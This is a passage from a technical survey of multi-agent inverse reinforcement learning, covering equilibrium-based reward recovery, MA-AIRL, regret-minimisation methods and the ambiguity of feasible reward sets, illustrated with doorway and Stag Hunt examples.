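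Other methods consider fewer hypotheses. AutoToM discards unlikely values before it runs the full calculation, and without this step it used 53% more tokens (the units of text a language model processes) for about the same accuracy. SIMPLE keeps 15 hypotheses at a time out of many thousands. This approach depends on good proposals, because a hypothesis that the program never proposes gets a probability of zero, however well it would have explained the agents' behaviour.

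## How can reward functions be recovered when the possible goals are not listed in advance?

Bayesian inverse planning scores only the hypotheses that the modeller lists in advance, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needs no such list. In its simplest version, IRL treats the reward as a set of unknown numbers, one for each state and joint action. The modeller does not have to think of "A wants the box for itself" beforehand, because some setting of the numbers already expresses it. Many settings usually fit the behaviour, so every IRL method also needs a rule for choosing among them.

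Natarajan and colleagues' 2010 multi-agent version of inverse reinforcement learning did not use game theory. It learned a reward for each agent from their uncoordinated behaviour, and a central controller then coordinated the agents by optimising a weighted sum of those rewards. This turns the game into a single-agent problem in which the controller chooses the joint action. The approach suits traffic signals, which they used as their test case, because signals have no interests of their own. But *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2014) points out that the method doesn't consider agents who compete.

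### Equilibrium as a set of inequalities

Lin and colleagues assume that the observer knows both players' complete policies and the transition function. The long-run value of the game to an agent is then a weighted sum of its unknown rewards:

$$V_i^{\pi} = (I - \gamma G_{\pi})^{-1} B_{\pi}\, r_i.$$

Here $r_i$ lists the agent's rewards, $B_\pi$ averages them over the actions that the players choose in each state, and $G_\pi$ holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The observer can calculate everything that multiplies $r_i$, so any claim that an agent could not have done better by acting differently becomes a linear inequality in the rewards.

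Take A at the doorway, with B walking on. Let $x$ be A's unknown reward for arriving, $w$ its reward for each step of waiting and $c$ its reward for each jam. Waiting twice and then crossing is worth $1.9w + 0.81x$. Pushing once before doing so is worth $c + 0.9(1.9w + 0.81x)$. A's first wait was the better choice only if

$$c \le 0.19w + 0.081x.$$

A crossed as soon as the door was clear, which adds the condition $x \ge 10w$, and its second wait adds a condition much like the one above. The true rewards ($x = 10$, $w = c = 0$) satisfy all of these conditions, as do all-zero rewards and rewards under which A barely cares about crossing but hates collisions ($x = 1$, $w = 0$, $c = -50$).

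In a zero-sum game B's reward is the negative of A's, so there is only one list $r$ to find, and both players' decisions constrain it. Lin and colleagues choose among the lists that satisfy the inequalities with a Gaussian prior, which has a mean $\mu$ (the observer's best guess at each reward) and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (which rewards the observer expects to move together). The answer is the most probable list that passes, found by minimising

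$$\tfrac{1}{2}(r - \mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (r - \mu)$$

subject to the inequalities. This is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves reliably.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on a version of Littman's soccer game with a "shoot" action, whose chance of success depends on the shooter's square. The observer had to work out where the goals were and how good each player was at shooting from each square. The researchers varied its prior guess from "having the ball is worth something" to knowing the goal squares. They ran each guess with and without telling the observer that a shot's value depends only on the shooter's position and that all other actions in a state are worth the same. An agent that planned with the learned rewards then played 10,000 rounds against one that planned with the true rewards, under a different rule for how often collisions transfer the ball.

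| Prior guess | Structural knowledge | Error in shooting probabilities | Decisive games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having the ball is good | no | 0.454 | 0% |
| Having the ball is good | yes | 0.067 | 49.6% |
| Goals are somewhere on the end columns | no | 0.217 | 37.6% |
| Goals are somewhere on the end columns | yes | 0.039 | 49.7% |
| Goals are on these squares | no | 0.206 | 37.6% |
| Goals are on these squares | yes | 0.026 | 49.2% |

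An agent that moved at random won 22.8% of its decisive games, so the rewards learned from the weakest prior led to worse play than moving at random. The observer knew the players' exact policies in every row, and knowing the structure of the rewards made more difference than starting from a better guess. That structure lets evidence about a shot from one position apply to every state in which the shooter stands there, whereas most rewards otherwise stay near the prior guess.

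The accuracy of the recovered rewards also depends on which actions the players had reason to take. When collisions seldom transfer the ball, players dribble all the way to the goal instead of shooting. Their policies then provide little information about the value of a shot, and Lin and colleagues found that the inferred shooting probabilities were less accurate.

### The solution concept changes the answer

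Zero-sum games are convenient because all their equilibria give a player the same value. In other games, the observer has to decide what kind of equilibrium the agents are playing. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, worked out the constraints for five solution concepts in two-player games. They assume the observer is told which concept applies, because the observer can't infer it from the actions alone.

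The doorway example shows how much depends on this. Suppose the observer sees B go first while A waits, and both in fact receive 10 for arriving. The table gives the condition each assumption imposes in every state. The paper's fourth and fifth concepts are the Nash and correlated equilibria with the highest total value.

| Assumption about the agents | Condition on the rewards | Allows the true rewards? |
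|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Neither agent gains by changing its own action | Yes |
| Correlated equilibrium | Neither gains by ignoring a shared signal, such as a traffic light | Yes |
| Cooperative strategy | No joint action gives the pair a higher total | No |
| Coordination equilibrium | No joint action gives either agent more | No |
| Adversarial equilibrium | Nash, and neither agent loses if the other changes its action | No |

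In the cooperative case, the pair's total is $9 + 8.1 = 17.1$ if B goes first and $10 + 8.1 = 18.1$ if A does, because B needs two steps and A only one. A cooperative pair with these rewards would therefore have sent A first. An observer who assumes cooperation and holds A's crossing at 10 must conclude that B's crossing is worth at least 21.1. The observer also can't tell which agent values it that much, since the cooperative condition involves only the sum $r_1 + r_2$, so the prior has to divide the sum between the agents.

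For the cooperative, coordination and adversarial cases, Lin and colleagues keep the quadratic program and change the inequalities. For the highest-value equilibria, they use a linear program instead, because the observer cannot compare the observed equilibrium with others that nobody played. The linear program keeps the Nash (or correlated) inequalities and searches for rewards under which the observed policies earn a high total and no single joint action would improve on it much. They assume the highest-value equilibrium is unique, which is not always true. If both people at the doorway needed one step, "A first" and "B first" would tie.

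Lin and colleagues tested these programs on two small grid games in which each agent gets 1 for reaching home. For the highest-value Nash equilibrium, the programs recovered the rewards with zero error in both games. Single-agent IRL, which treats the other player as part of the environment, had errors of 0.27 and 0.28. An earlier method by Reddy and colleagues, which assumes Nash play and infers the agents' rewards one at a time, had errors of about 0.10. The comparison somewhat favours the new programs, because Lin and colleagues gave them the right solution concept and built knowledge of the game into several of the priors.

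### MA-AIRL: learning rewards from trajectories

The soccer game has 800 states and up to six actions per player, which makes up to 28,800 unknown rewards. A table cannot list every reward when positions are continuous, and few observers know anyone's complete policy. Yu and colleagues designed multi-agent adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (MA-AIRL) for such cases. It represents each player's reward function with a neural network, and it needs recorded trajectories and an environment or simulator for trying out policies.

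MA-AIRL extends maximum-entropy IRL, a single-agent method that assumes a trajectory becomes exponentially more probable as its total reward rises. The observer picks the reward function that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. To do the same in a game, the observer needs a formula for the probability of a joint action given every agent's rewards. Quantal response equilibrium does not give one directly, because it defines each agent's policy in terms of the others' policies.

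Yu and colleagues therefore define a new solution concept, the logistic stochastic best-response equilibrium (LSBRE). For a one-shot game, the construction is:

1. Start from any joint action.
2. Let one agent redraw its action with the softmax formula, taking the others' current actions as given.
3. Let the next agent do the same, and keep going round.

The frequencies of the joint actions settle into a fixed distribution, which is the equilibrium. In a Markov game with a last step, the same procedure runs in every state, working backwards from that step. Action values replace immediate rewards, with a bonus for keeping later choices random.

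The LSBRE differs from quantal response equilibrium because each agent responds to what the other is doing, not to what it does on average. In a one-shot doorway game, for example, a person gets 2 for going through alone, 1 for letting the other through, and nothing if both go or both wait. With $\lambda = 1$, agents in quantal response equilibrium each go independently with probability 0.57, so exactly one goes 49% of the time. In the LSBRE, exactly one goes 80% of the time. The LSBRE therefore assumes more coordination than simultaneous, independent choices would produce.

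### Why a pseudolikelihood

The natural next step would be to choose reward parameters $\omega$ that maximise the joint probability of the recorded actions. But the settled distribution generally has no closed formula, only a procedure that approaches it. Yu and colleagues replace the joint probability with a product of conditional ones:

$$\pi(a \mid s; \omega) \;\longrightarrow\; \prod_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i(a_i \mid a_{-i}, s; \omega_i).$$

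Each factor is the probability of one agent's action given the others' actions, which is the softmax in step 2. Statisticians call the product a pseudolikelihood. In the one-shot doorway, the joint probability that A goes and B waits is 0.40, while the pseudolikelihood is $0.88 \times 0.73 = 0.64$. Over the four joint actions, the pseudolikelihoods add up to 1.37, so they aren't joint probabilities. They can still be used for estimation, because Yu and colleagues prove that, as the number of trajectories grows, maximising the pseudolikelihood leads to the same parameters as maximising the true likelihood. The proof assumes that the experts play an LSBRE, and the method as a whole assumes that this equilibrium is unique.

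### How a classifier yields a reward

The remaining obstacle is the normalising constant that makes the probabilities of whole trajectories sum to one, because calculating it means summing over every possible trajectory. MA-AIRL estimates it by adversarial training, using two networks for each agent. A policy $q_i$ is trained to behave like expert $i$, and a classifier, the discriminator $D_i$, is trained to tell the expert's actions from the policy's.

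The best possible discriminator would output the expert's probability for an action divided by the sum of the expert's and the policy's. MA-AIRL builds this form in:

$$D_i = \frac{\exp(f_i)}{\exp(f_i) + q_i(a_i \mid s)}.$$

Since $q_i$ is a known number, training can only adjust $f_i$, and at the optimum $\exp(f_i)$ has to equal the expert's probability. For a softmax agent with $\lambda = 1$, the logarithm of that probability is the advantage of the action, meaning its value minus the value of the state. An advantage consists of the immediate reward plus the change in value from this state to the next, so MA-AIRL splits $f_i$ in the same way:

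$$f_i = g_i(s, a) + \gamma h_i(s') - h_i(s).$$

The network $g_i$ is the recovered reward, and $h_i$ accounts for the state values. MA-AIRL builds this structure into its discriminator, whereas its predecessor, MA-GAIL, imitates behaviour with an ordinary discriminator. Once the imitation is perfect, an ordinary discriminator outputs one half for every input, so it contains no information about rewards. MA-AIRL's discriminator also outputs one half, but $f_i$ still varies across states and actions.

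The algorithm differs somewhat from its derivation. In the pseudolikelihood, an agent's action depends on the other agents' current actions, but the policy $q_i$ in the discriminator depends only on the state. In the experiments, each agent's reward network also took that agent's own actions as input but not the other agents'.

### What MA-AIRL recovered, and what came after

In 2019, Yu and colleagues tested MA-AIRL on three simulated tasks with simple moving particles. In cooperative navigation, three agents spread out over three landmarks. In cooperative communication, a speaker directs a listener to a landmark. In keep-away, one agent heads for a target while an adversary works out which target it is and gets in the way. The experts were programs trained on the true rewards, and the observer received 200 episodes of 50 steps each.

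MA-AIRL imitated the experts well. In navigation it scored −47.5, compared with −43.2 for the experts, −52.8 for MA-GAIL and −391.3 for random agents. It recovered the rewards less exactly. In keep-away, the linear correlation between its inferred rewards and the true ones was 0.72 for the agent and 0.67 for the adversary, so a straight-line fit to the inferred rewards accounts for about half of the variation in the true ones. MA-GAIL's correlations were lower, at 0.50 and 0.39. MA-AIRL also had the higher correlations in the cooperative tasks.

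Jeon, Barde and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic*, could not reproduce these correlations, though they say differences between the two implementations may be the reason. They also found that some learned rewards correlated poorly with the true ones but could still be used to train new agents to behave like the experts. Correlation with the true rewards is therefore a stricter test than whether the learned rewards can train such agents in the same environment.

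Jeon and colleagues' method, MA-DAAC, keeps MA-AIRL's discriminators but changes how the policies learn. It reuses old experience, and the agents share a network that estimates action values and learns which other agents to attend to. Jeon and colleagues tested the recovered rewards by training new agents on them. In a task with 8, 12 or 16 agents, where stationary towers direct moving rovers, MA-DAAC needed far fewer interactions with the environment than MA-AIRL, and agents trained on its rewards performed better. Results still declined as the number of agents grew.

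They also describe why the reward in the communication task can't ignore the agent's actions. In single-agent work, rewards that ignore actions tend to hold up better when the environment changes. In the communication task, however, the speaker's message is its action. A discriminator given only the speaker's observations can't distinguish a correct message from a wrong one, so the speaker never learns what to say.

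### One single-agent problem per agent

The Nash condition permits a simpler approach. Each inequality compares an agent's own policy with an alternative while everyone else's policy stays fixed, and it contains only that agent's reward. The observer can therefore fold the others' observed policies into the transition function,

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}),$$

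and solve an ordinary IRL problem for agent $i$. After doing this for all $N$ agents, the observer has rewards under which the observed policies form a Nash equilibrium. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021) proposed this reduction in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It scales well, and any improvement in single-agent IRL carries over.

It also differs from treating B as a moving obstacle, since it infers a reward for B too. But it still infers each agent's reward by treating the partners' habits as part of the environment. Fu and colleagues found that rewards learned in this naive way tend to lack structure, and that agents who optimise them can behave badly with partners who weren't in the training data.

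Suppose that, in the doorway example, the procedure returns a reward for A of 1 for each step of waiting while B has not yet crossed, and 1 for going through afterwards. If B walks on, A's best policy under this reward is to wait twice and then go, exactly as observed. Now pair A with someone who holds back until A is through. Waiting for ever is worth 10 to A and going through is worth nothing, so neither ever goes through. Under the true reward, A would have gone through at once. Both rewards fit the original data perfectly, and no amount of further data on the same pair playing the same policies would distinguish them.

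### Inference as a contest

Goktas and colleagues give the strongest guarantees of computation. Their method starts from a game whose rewards depend on unknown parameters $\theta$, and treats inference as a contest between a "stabiliser", which picks the parameters, and a "destabiliser", which picks a deviation $\pi_i'$ for every agent:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{\pi'} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}; \theta) - u_i(\pi; \theta) \right].$$

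The sum is the agents' total regret, which is what they could have gained by deviating one at a time from the observed policies $\pi$. It is zero exactly when $\pi$ is a Nash equilibrium under $\theta$. Suppose the current guess in the doorway example gives A 10 for arriving and 5 for every jam. The destabiliser finds that A should push for ever, which would earn 50, compared with 8.1 under the observed policy. A's regret is therefore 41.9, and the stabiliser then lowers the reward for jams. The algorithm alternates small destabiliser and stabiliser steps and averages the parameters it passes through.

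Computing a Nash equilibrium is hard in general, but the inverse problem is easier because the observed policies are fixed. The destabiliser only has to find best responses to them, without having to make the agents' choices consistent with one another. If regret is also a convex function of the parameters, as it is when the rewards are weighted sums with unknown weights, the stabiliser can't get stuck in a poor local solution. In one-shot games with finitely many actions, the destabiliser's problem is concave, so it can't get stuck either. In Markov games its problem is not concave, but under the paper's assumptions any policy that small changes cannot improve is already close to the best.

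The running time is then polynomial, but the proven bound for Markov games is impractical. It grows with the tenth power of the desired precision, so halving the permitted error multiplies the number of steps by 1,024. The algorithm also requires a simulator that returns rewards and transition probabilities together with their derivatives. If the observer has only sampled histories, it must find an equilibrium as well as the parameters, which brings back the original difficulty. In that case, Goktas and colleagues guarantee only a point at which small changes no longer improve the solution.

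Their experiments distinguish unusually clearly between explaining the observed behaviour and recovering the true parameters. They generated 500 instances of each of several one-shot economic games with known parameters. In the Fisher markets, buyers with budgets purchase goods, and a buyer's "type" is how much they value each good. Exploitability is the total regret that remains under the inferred parameters.

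| Game | Unknown | True parameters recovered | Average exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher market, linear | Budgets | 100% | 0.0018 |
| Fisher market, linear | Budgets and types | 12% | 0.0119 |
| Fisher market, Cobb–Douglas | Budgets | 100% | 0.0004 |
| Fisher market, Cobb–Douglas | Budgets and types | 99.6% | 0.0004 |
| Fisher market, Leontief | Budgets | 36.8% | 0.2240 |
| Fisher market, Leontief | Budgets and types | 1% | 0.1949 |
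| Cournot competition | Cost and demand parameters | 95.2% | 0.0000 |
| Bertrand oligopoly | Cost and demand parameters | 78% | 0.0011 |

In the linear market with unknown types, the algorithm usually found wrong parameters that still explained the behaviour almost perfectly. Leontief buyers, who want goods in fixed proportions, have payoffs with kinks where derivatives don't exist, and for them the search often failed to find any good explanation.

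Goktas and colleagues also modelled the Spanish electricity market as a Markov game between resellers and consumers, fitted it to hourly prices and total demand, and predicted later prices. The model's squared error was half that of ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method. They describe final training data that run to December 2018 and test data that begin in January 2018, so the two may overlap by a year, although both methods would have benefited from this. Nobody knows the true rewards in this market, so the result is evidence that the model can forecast prices, but not that it correctly describes what resellers and consumers want.

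The equilibrium methods guarantee only that the rewards they recover explain the behaviour, or fit it under an assumed model. The set of all rewards that explain the behaviour, known as the feasible reward set, can be very large.

| Method | Knowledge of the dynamics | Solution concept | Output | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum quadratic program | Full transition function | Minimax (Nash) | One reward table | Most probable reward under the prior that fits the policies |
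| General-sum programs | Full transition function | One of five, given in advance | Two reward tables | The policies satisfy the chosen conditions; only a heuristic picks out the highest-value equilibria |
| MA-AIRL | Simulator or environment | LSBRE | Reward network and policy for each agent | Pseudolikelihood is consistent with unlimited data; the proof does not cover the adversarial training |
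| $N$ single-agent problems | Whatever the single-agent method needs | Nash | One reward per agent | Nash equilibrium, if every single-agent solution is exact |
| Min-max | Simulator with derivatives | Nash, extendable to others | Reward parameters | Approximate equilibrium in polynomial time, if the policies are known and regret is convex |

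## Why can many different sets of goals explain the same joint behaviour?

Rewards of zero fit any Nash equilibrium, but an observer can easily dismiss them. Other wrong rewards look sensible and fit just as well, because behaviour reveals only comparisons between actions. If an agent chooses one action over another, it presumably expected at least as much reward from it, given what the others were doing. An observer cannot detect any change to the rewards that preserves all these comparisons.

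In *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Freihaut and Ramponi (2025) worked out which rewards fit an observed equilibrium of a Markov game. They describe some ambiguity that also arises in single-agent problems and some that exists only because there are other agents.

### Potential shaping

At the doorway, A gets 10 for arriving on the far side. Suppose instead that A gets nothing for arriving but loses 1 for every step that leaves it on the near side. If B keeps walking, waiting twice and then crossing is worth 8.1 to A under the first reward and −1.9 under the second. Pushing once first lowers these values to 7.29 and −2.71. Waiting is better by 0.81 under both rewards, and all of A's other comparisons also give the same results. We therefore can't tell from A's choices whether it is rewarded for reaching the far side or penalised for staying on the near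 side.

This is an example of potential shaping. Pick any number $h(s)$ for every state and change the reward to

$$r_i'(s, a) = r_i(s, a) + h(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, h(s').$$

The amount that the agent loses on entering a state comes back when it leaves, so over time the added terms cancel except for the first one:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \left(h(s^t) - \gamma h(s^{t+1})\right)\right] = h(s^0).$$

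In the doorway example, $h$ is −10 while A is on the near side and 0 afterwards. Adding a constant to every reward is the special case where $h$ is the same in every state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, adding 1 to every reward is the same as setting $h = 10$ everywhere.

In a Markov game, each agent can have its own $h$. The leftover term $h(s^0)$ doesn't depend on the agents' actions, so shaping preserves every equilibrium of the game, including those the observer hasn't seen.

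Shaping changes how well off an agent seems to be. Freihaut and Ramponi restate a theorem by Cao and colleagues (2021) about a single softmax agent that also values keeping its choices random. For any values the observer assigns to the states, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy. So the observer can't tell from A's choices whether standing at the doorway is worth 8.1 or −1.9 to A.

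### Averages over what the others do

Suppose that A decides every day whether to eat at the canteen or at home, and that B is at the canteen on half of the days, at random. A has to decide before knowing whether B will be there. Eating at home is worth 1.2 to A. Perhaps A wants company, and the canteen is worth 2 to A when B is there and 0 otherwise. Or perhaps A likes the food, and the canteen is worth 1 either way. The canteen is worth 1 on average in both cases, so both explanations predict that A will go there equally often, on 40% of days if $\lambda = 2$.

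If B starts going on 80% of days, the canteen is worth 1.6 to an A who wants company, who would now go on 69% of days. It is still worth 1 to an A who likes the food, who would now go on 40% of days. While B's habits stayed fixed, the observer couldn't tell whether A's goal involved B.

In general, an observer can add to agent $i$'s reward any function $d$ that averages to zero over the others' actions:

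$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, d(s, a_i, a_{-i}) = 0 \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a_i.$$

Knowing the agents' exact policies doesn't help. For agents in a quantal response equilibrium, Freihaut and Ramponi derive what a policy reveals about the reward:

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, r_i(s, a_i, a_{-i}) = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \pi_i(a_i \mid s) + V_i(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P_i(s' \mid s, a_i)\, V_i(s').$$

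Here $P_i$ is the transition function averaged over the others' policies, and $V_i$ includes a bonus for keeping choices random. Only the average reward appears on the left. The state values $V_i$ on the right can be chosen freely, and this freedom is potential shaping again.

If two agents have five actions each in 100 states, each agent's reward function consists of 2,500 numbers, but the observer gets only 500 equations for them. These equations also contain 100 unknown state values.

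The ambiguity is especially bad for situations that are rare but not impossible. If B goes to the canteen on only 1% of days, the observer can raise A's reward on those days by 99 and lower it on the other days by 1 without changing the average. Small errors in the estimated policies can also cause large errors in the inferred reward for rare situations. Freihaut and Ramponi give an upper bound on this error, with roughly the square of the probability of the other agent's action in the denominator.

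### Outcomes that never happen

An action that B never takes has zero weight in A's average, so the observer can assign A any reward for the cases where B takes it. Such unused actions are normal in a pure Nash equilibrium, where every agent takes one particular action in each state.

Freihaut and Ramponi define the feasible reward set of an observed Nash equilibrium $\pi$ as all the rewards under which no agent could gain, in any state, by changing its own policy:

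$$\mathcal{R}(\pi) = \left\{ (r_1, \dots, r_N) : V_i^{(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})}(s) \ge V_i^{(\pi_i', \pi_{-i})}(s) \ \text{ for all } i,\, s,\, \pi_i' \right\}.$$

These conditions are linear in the rewards, so the average of two feasible reward functions is also feasible.

For a pure equilibrium, they also give a formula for the rewards in the set. Let $a_i^*(s)$ be the action that agent $i$ takes in state $s$. Its reward function is feasible if there are numbers $V_i(s)$, which can be anything, and losses $L_i(s, a_i)$, which can't be negative, such that

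$$r_i(s, a_i, a_{-i}^*) = V_i(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}^*)\, V_i(s') - L_i(s, a_i),$$

with $L_i = 0$ for the action that the agent actually takes. $L_i$ is what agent $i$ would lose by deviating once and then returning to its policy. The observed behaviour shows that this loss isn't negative but not how big it is.

The formula covers only joint actions in which all the other agents do what they did in the observed equilibrium. Agent $i$'s rewards for all other joint actions can take any value. With four agents and five actions each, there are 625 joint actions in a state, and the observed equilibrium constrains agent $i$'s rewards for 5 of them.

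(The formula that Freihaut and Ramponi print in the latest version of their paper differs on this point. It also applies to joint actions in which others deviate, and sets $L_i$ to zero there. But the Nash condition doesn't require this, and their own Stag Hunt example treats those rewards as free. Read literally, the printed formula would exclude the true rewards of that game.)

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone. Suppose each hunter gets 3 from a shared stag, 2 from a hare, and 0 from hunting stag alone. The game then has two pure Nash equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare, because in each a hunter who switched alone would get less.

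An observer sees both hunt stag. This gives only two conditions, one for each hunter:

$$r_A(\text{stag}, \text{stag}) \ge r_A(\text{hare}, \text{stag}), \qquad r_B(\text{stag}, \text{stag}) \ge r_B(\text{stag}, \text{hare}),$$

where A's action comes first. The other four numbers in the game don't appear at all. The table compares the true game with two sets of feasible rewards that Freihaut and Ramponi give as examples. Each cell lists A's reward and then B's.

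| | Both stag | A stag, B hare | A hare, B stag | Both hare | Pure Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True game | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 2, 2 | Both stag; both hare |
| First alternative | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | Both stag |
| Second alternative | 2, 2 | −1, 2 | 2, −1 | −10, −10 | Both stag; one stag and one hare, either way round |

Under the first alternative, hunting stag is better whatever the other hunter does, so it is no longer risky. Under the second, the worst outcome is for both to hunt hare, so a hunter who expects the other to choose hare should choose stag, whereas in the true game that hunter should choose hare too. Both alternatives explain the observed hunt perfectly, but neither describes the strategic problem the hunters face.

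### Why matching values is a poor test

In simulations, where researchers know the true rewards, they can test the recovered rewards by training new agents on them. In single-agent problems, they can check whether the new agent earns as much true reward as the original. This works because all optimal policies earn the same total.

In games, different equilibria can have different values. If the new agents both hunt hare, they earn 2 each instead of 3, even though they are playing an equilibrium of the true game. Agents can also pass the test without playing an equilibrium. In rock, paper, scissors, two players who always choose rock tie every time, so their average score is zero, the same as in equilibrium. But they are not in equilibrium, because either could win every round by switching to paper.

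Freihaut and Ramponi therefore use the Nash imitation gap, which they adapt from work on multi-agent imitation learning. Let $\hat{\pi}$ be the policies that the new agents learn from the recovered rewards. The gap is the most that any one of them could gain by deviating, measured by the *true* rewards:

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat{\pi}) = \max_i \max_{\pi_i'} \left[ u_i(\pi_i', \hat{\pi}_{-i}) - u_i(\hat{\pi}) \right].$$

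The gap is zero if the new policies are a Nash equilibrium of the true game, and positive otherwise. It is zero for two hare hunters, and 1 for two players who always choose rock if a win is worth 1. Goktas and colleagues minimise a similar regret, but they evaluate the observed policies under the inferred rewards, so that regret can be zero while the Nash imitation gap is large. For example, the observed hunt has zero regret under the second alternative in the table. But if new agents learn from that alternative that one should hunt stag and the other hare, the stag hunter gets nothing in the true game and would gain 2 by switching to hare.

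In a Markov game, such a mistake can also reduce the agents' rewards on later steps. Freihaut and Ramponi prove this with a game in which two agents simultaneously choose one of two places to meet. If they pick the same place, the agent who prefers it gets 3, the other gets 2, and both get 1 on every later step. If they pick different places, they get nothing and never have another chance to meet.

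The observer sees them meet at the first place. One set of feasible rewards gives the agents 1 per step for having missed each other, the same as for being together at the first place, and −1 per step for being together at the second. Under these rewards, missing each other is also an equilibrium. If new agents learn this equilibrium, each going to its own favourite place, their Nash imitation gap is $2 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. This is 11 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 101 for $\gamma = 0.99$. The gap is of order $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is the largest possible for bounded rewards, up to a constant factor.

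The proof shows that some feasible rewards lead to such failures, but not that any particular algorithm would choose those rewards. To test less carefully chosen rewards, Freihaut and Ramponi ran 10,000 trials on the same game. In each, they picked a feasible reward function and then one of its equilibria at random. They found some that were not equilibria in the true game, where an agent could gain by deviating from them. How often this happens depends on how the algorithm picks from the feasible set.

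A gap of zero doesn't guarantee good results either. If one hunter learns to hunt hare from the recovered rewards and is then paired with one of the original stag hunters, the stag hunter gets nothing. Each is following a policy from a different equilibrium of the true game. The newcomer couldn't have known which equilibrium to expect even from the true rewards.

### Which ambiguities spoil predictions

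These ambiguities matter when a new partner or new rules change the comparisons the agents face. An observer can ignore them if the aim is only to explain past play, or to predict what the same agents will do if nothing changes.

Potential shaping is harmless when only the partner changes. The formula holds for every joint action, so the shaping terms cancel whatever policy the new partner follows. But if the observer has built the old partner's policy into the transition function, as in the reduction to $N$ single-agent problems by Fu and colleagues, the terms cancel on average under that policy and may not cancel under a new partner's.

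A shaped reward can also give wrong predictions when the transition rules change. Suppose A walks through a door into a room and gets 10 on the next step for drinking coffee there. With $h = -10$ in the coffee room and 0 everywhere else, A gets 9 for walking through the door and nothing for the coffee. The two reward functions predict the same behaviour as long as the door leads to the coffee. If somebody moves the coffee room behind a different door, an agent with the true reward will use the new door, while an agent with the shaped reward will keep using the old one.

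| Source of ambiguity | New partner, same rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | Harmless if computed from joint actions | Can mislead |
| Averaging over others | Can mislead | Harmless only if the others' policies stay the same |
| Outcomes that never happen | Can mislead | Can mislead |
| Several equilibria | Can mislead, even with the true rewards | Can mislead, even with the true rewards |

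New rules usually give the other agents a reason to change their policies, so the exception in the second row is narrow.

However, an observer doesn't have to pick one reward function from the feasible set. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* recommends estimating the whole set and leaving the choice to whoever uses it, who may know more about the game. The observer can also look for predictions that hold under every feasible reward function. In the Stag Hunt, none of these functions gives A a reason to switch to hare as long as B hunts stag. But they differ on what A should do if B hunts hare, so the observer shouldn't predict that from this evidence.

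In simple cases, recovered rewards can still be useful under new rules. Freihaut and Ramponi recorded two agents in Nash equilibrium on a three-by-three grid where every move succeeded, then recovered rewards from their behaviour. They changed the grid in two ways: in one version, some upward moves failed half the time, and in the other, an obstacle blocked the middle. A program that copied the agents' original actions did reasonably well in the first version, but with the obstacle, one of its agents never reached its goal. With enough samples, agents who planned with the recovered rewards had a smaller Nash imitation gap than the copying program. The researchers picked those rewards from the feasible set by a rule that favours a large margin between the observed actions and the alternatives, so the result depends on that rule as well as on the data.

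### How hard the inverse problem is to compute

For two agents with known policies, finding feasible rewards is computationally easy, because the conditions are linear inequalities. With many agents, even writing the rewards down becomes a problem, because there are so many joint actions. Thirty agents with two actions each have more than a billion joint actions in every state.

Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2015) therefore studied games with a compact description, such as those in which each agent's payoff depends on only a few of the others. According to Freihaut and Ramponi's summary of the results, an observer who knows the structure of the game can find, in polynomial time, payoffs that explain an observed coarse correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the agents follow a shared signal, and none would gain by committing to a fixed action before seeing it. If the observer must also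 work out the structure, such as who affects whose payoffs, the problem is NP-hard, so an algorithm that solved every case quickly would also solve many other problems that have no known fast method.

Freihaut and Ramponi conclude that we shouldn't expect polynomial-time algorithms for the inverse Nash problem without further assumptions. Goktas and colleagues' polynomial-time method is consistent with this because it relies on such assumptions.

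Predicting new behaviour from inferred rewards requires computing an equilibrium, which is hard in general even for two agents. The same difficulty affects a stricter definition of the feasible set, considered by Freihaut and Ramponi, that admits only rewards under which *every* equilibrium of the true game is still an equilibrium. This would exclude both alternatives to the Stag Hunt, because both agents hunting hare is not an equilibrium in either. But the observer would need to know all the equilibria of a game whose rewards are unknown, and computing just one is intractable in general even when the rewards are known.

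The feasible set is also hard to estimate from samples. If the agents are assumed to play an exact Nash equilibrium, the set is much smaller when an agent takes an action rarely than when it never does, and a finite sample may not distinguish the two cases. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* proves that, for this reason, no fixed number of observations is enough to estimate the set reliably for every exact Nash equilibrium. If the observer can assume a minimum probability for every action the agents ever use, reliable estimation becomes possible, and the number of observations needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error.

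For pure equilibria in Markov games, where the observer also has to learn the transition function, Freihaut and Ramponi prove that the required number of samples is at most of the order

$$\frac{\gamma^2 R_{\max}^2\, |S| \prod_i |A_i|}{(1-\gamma)^4\, \varepsilon^2},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, measured by the Nash imitation gap. Every additional agent with five actions multiplies the bound by five, and raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by about 12,000. These samples allow the observer to estimate the feasible set accurately, but they don't show which of the rewards in it is the true one.

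## Which further observations or assumptions narrow the goals down?
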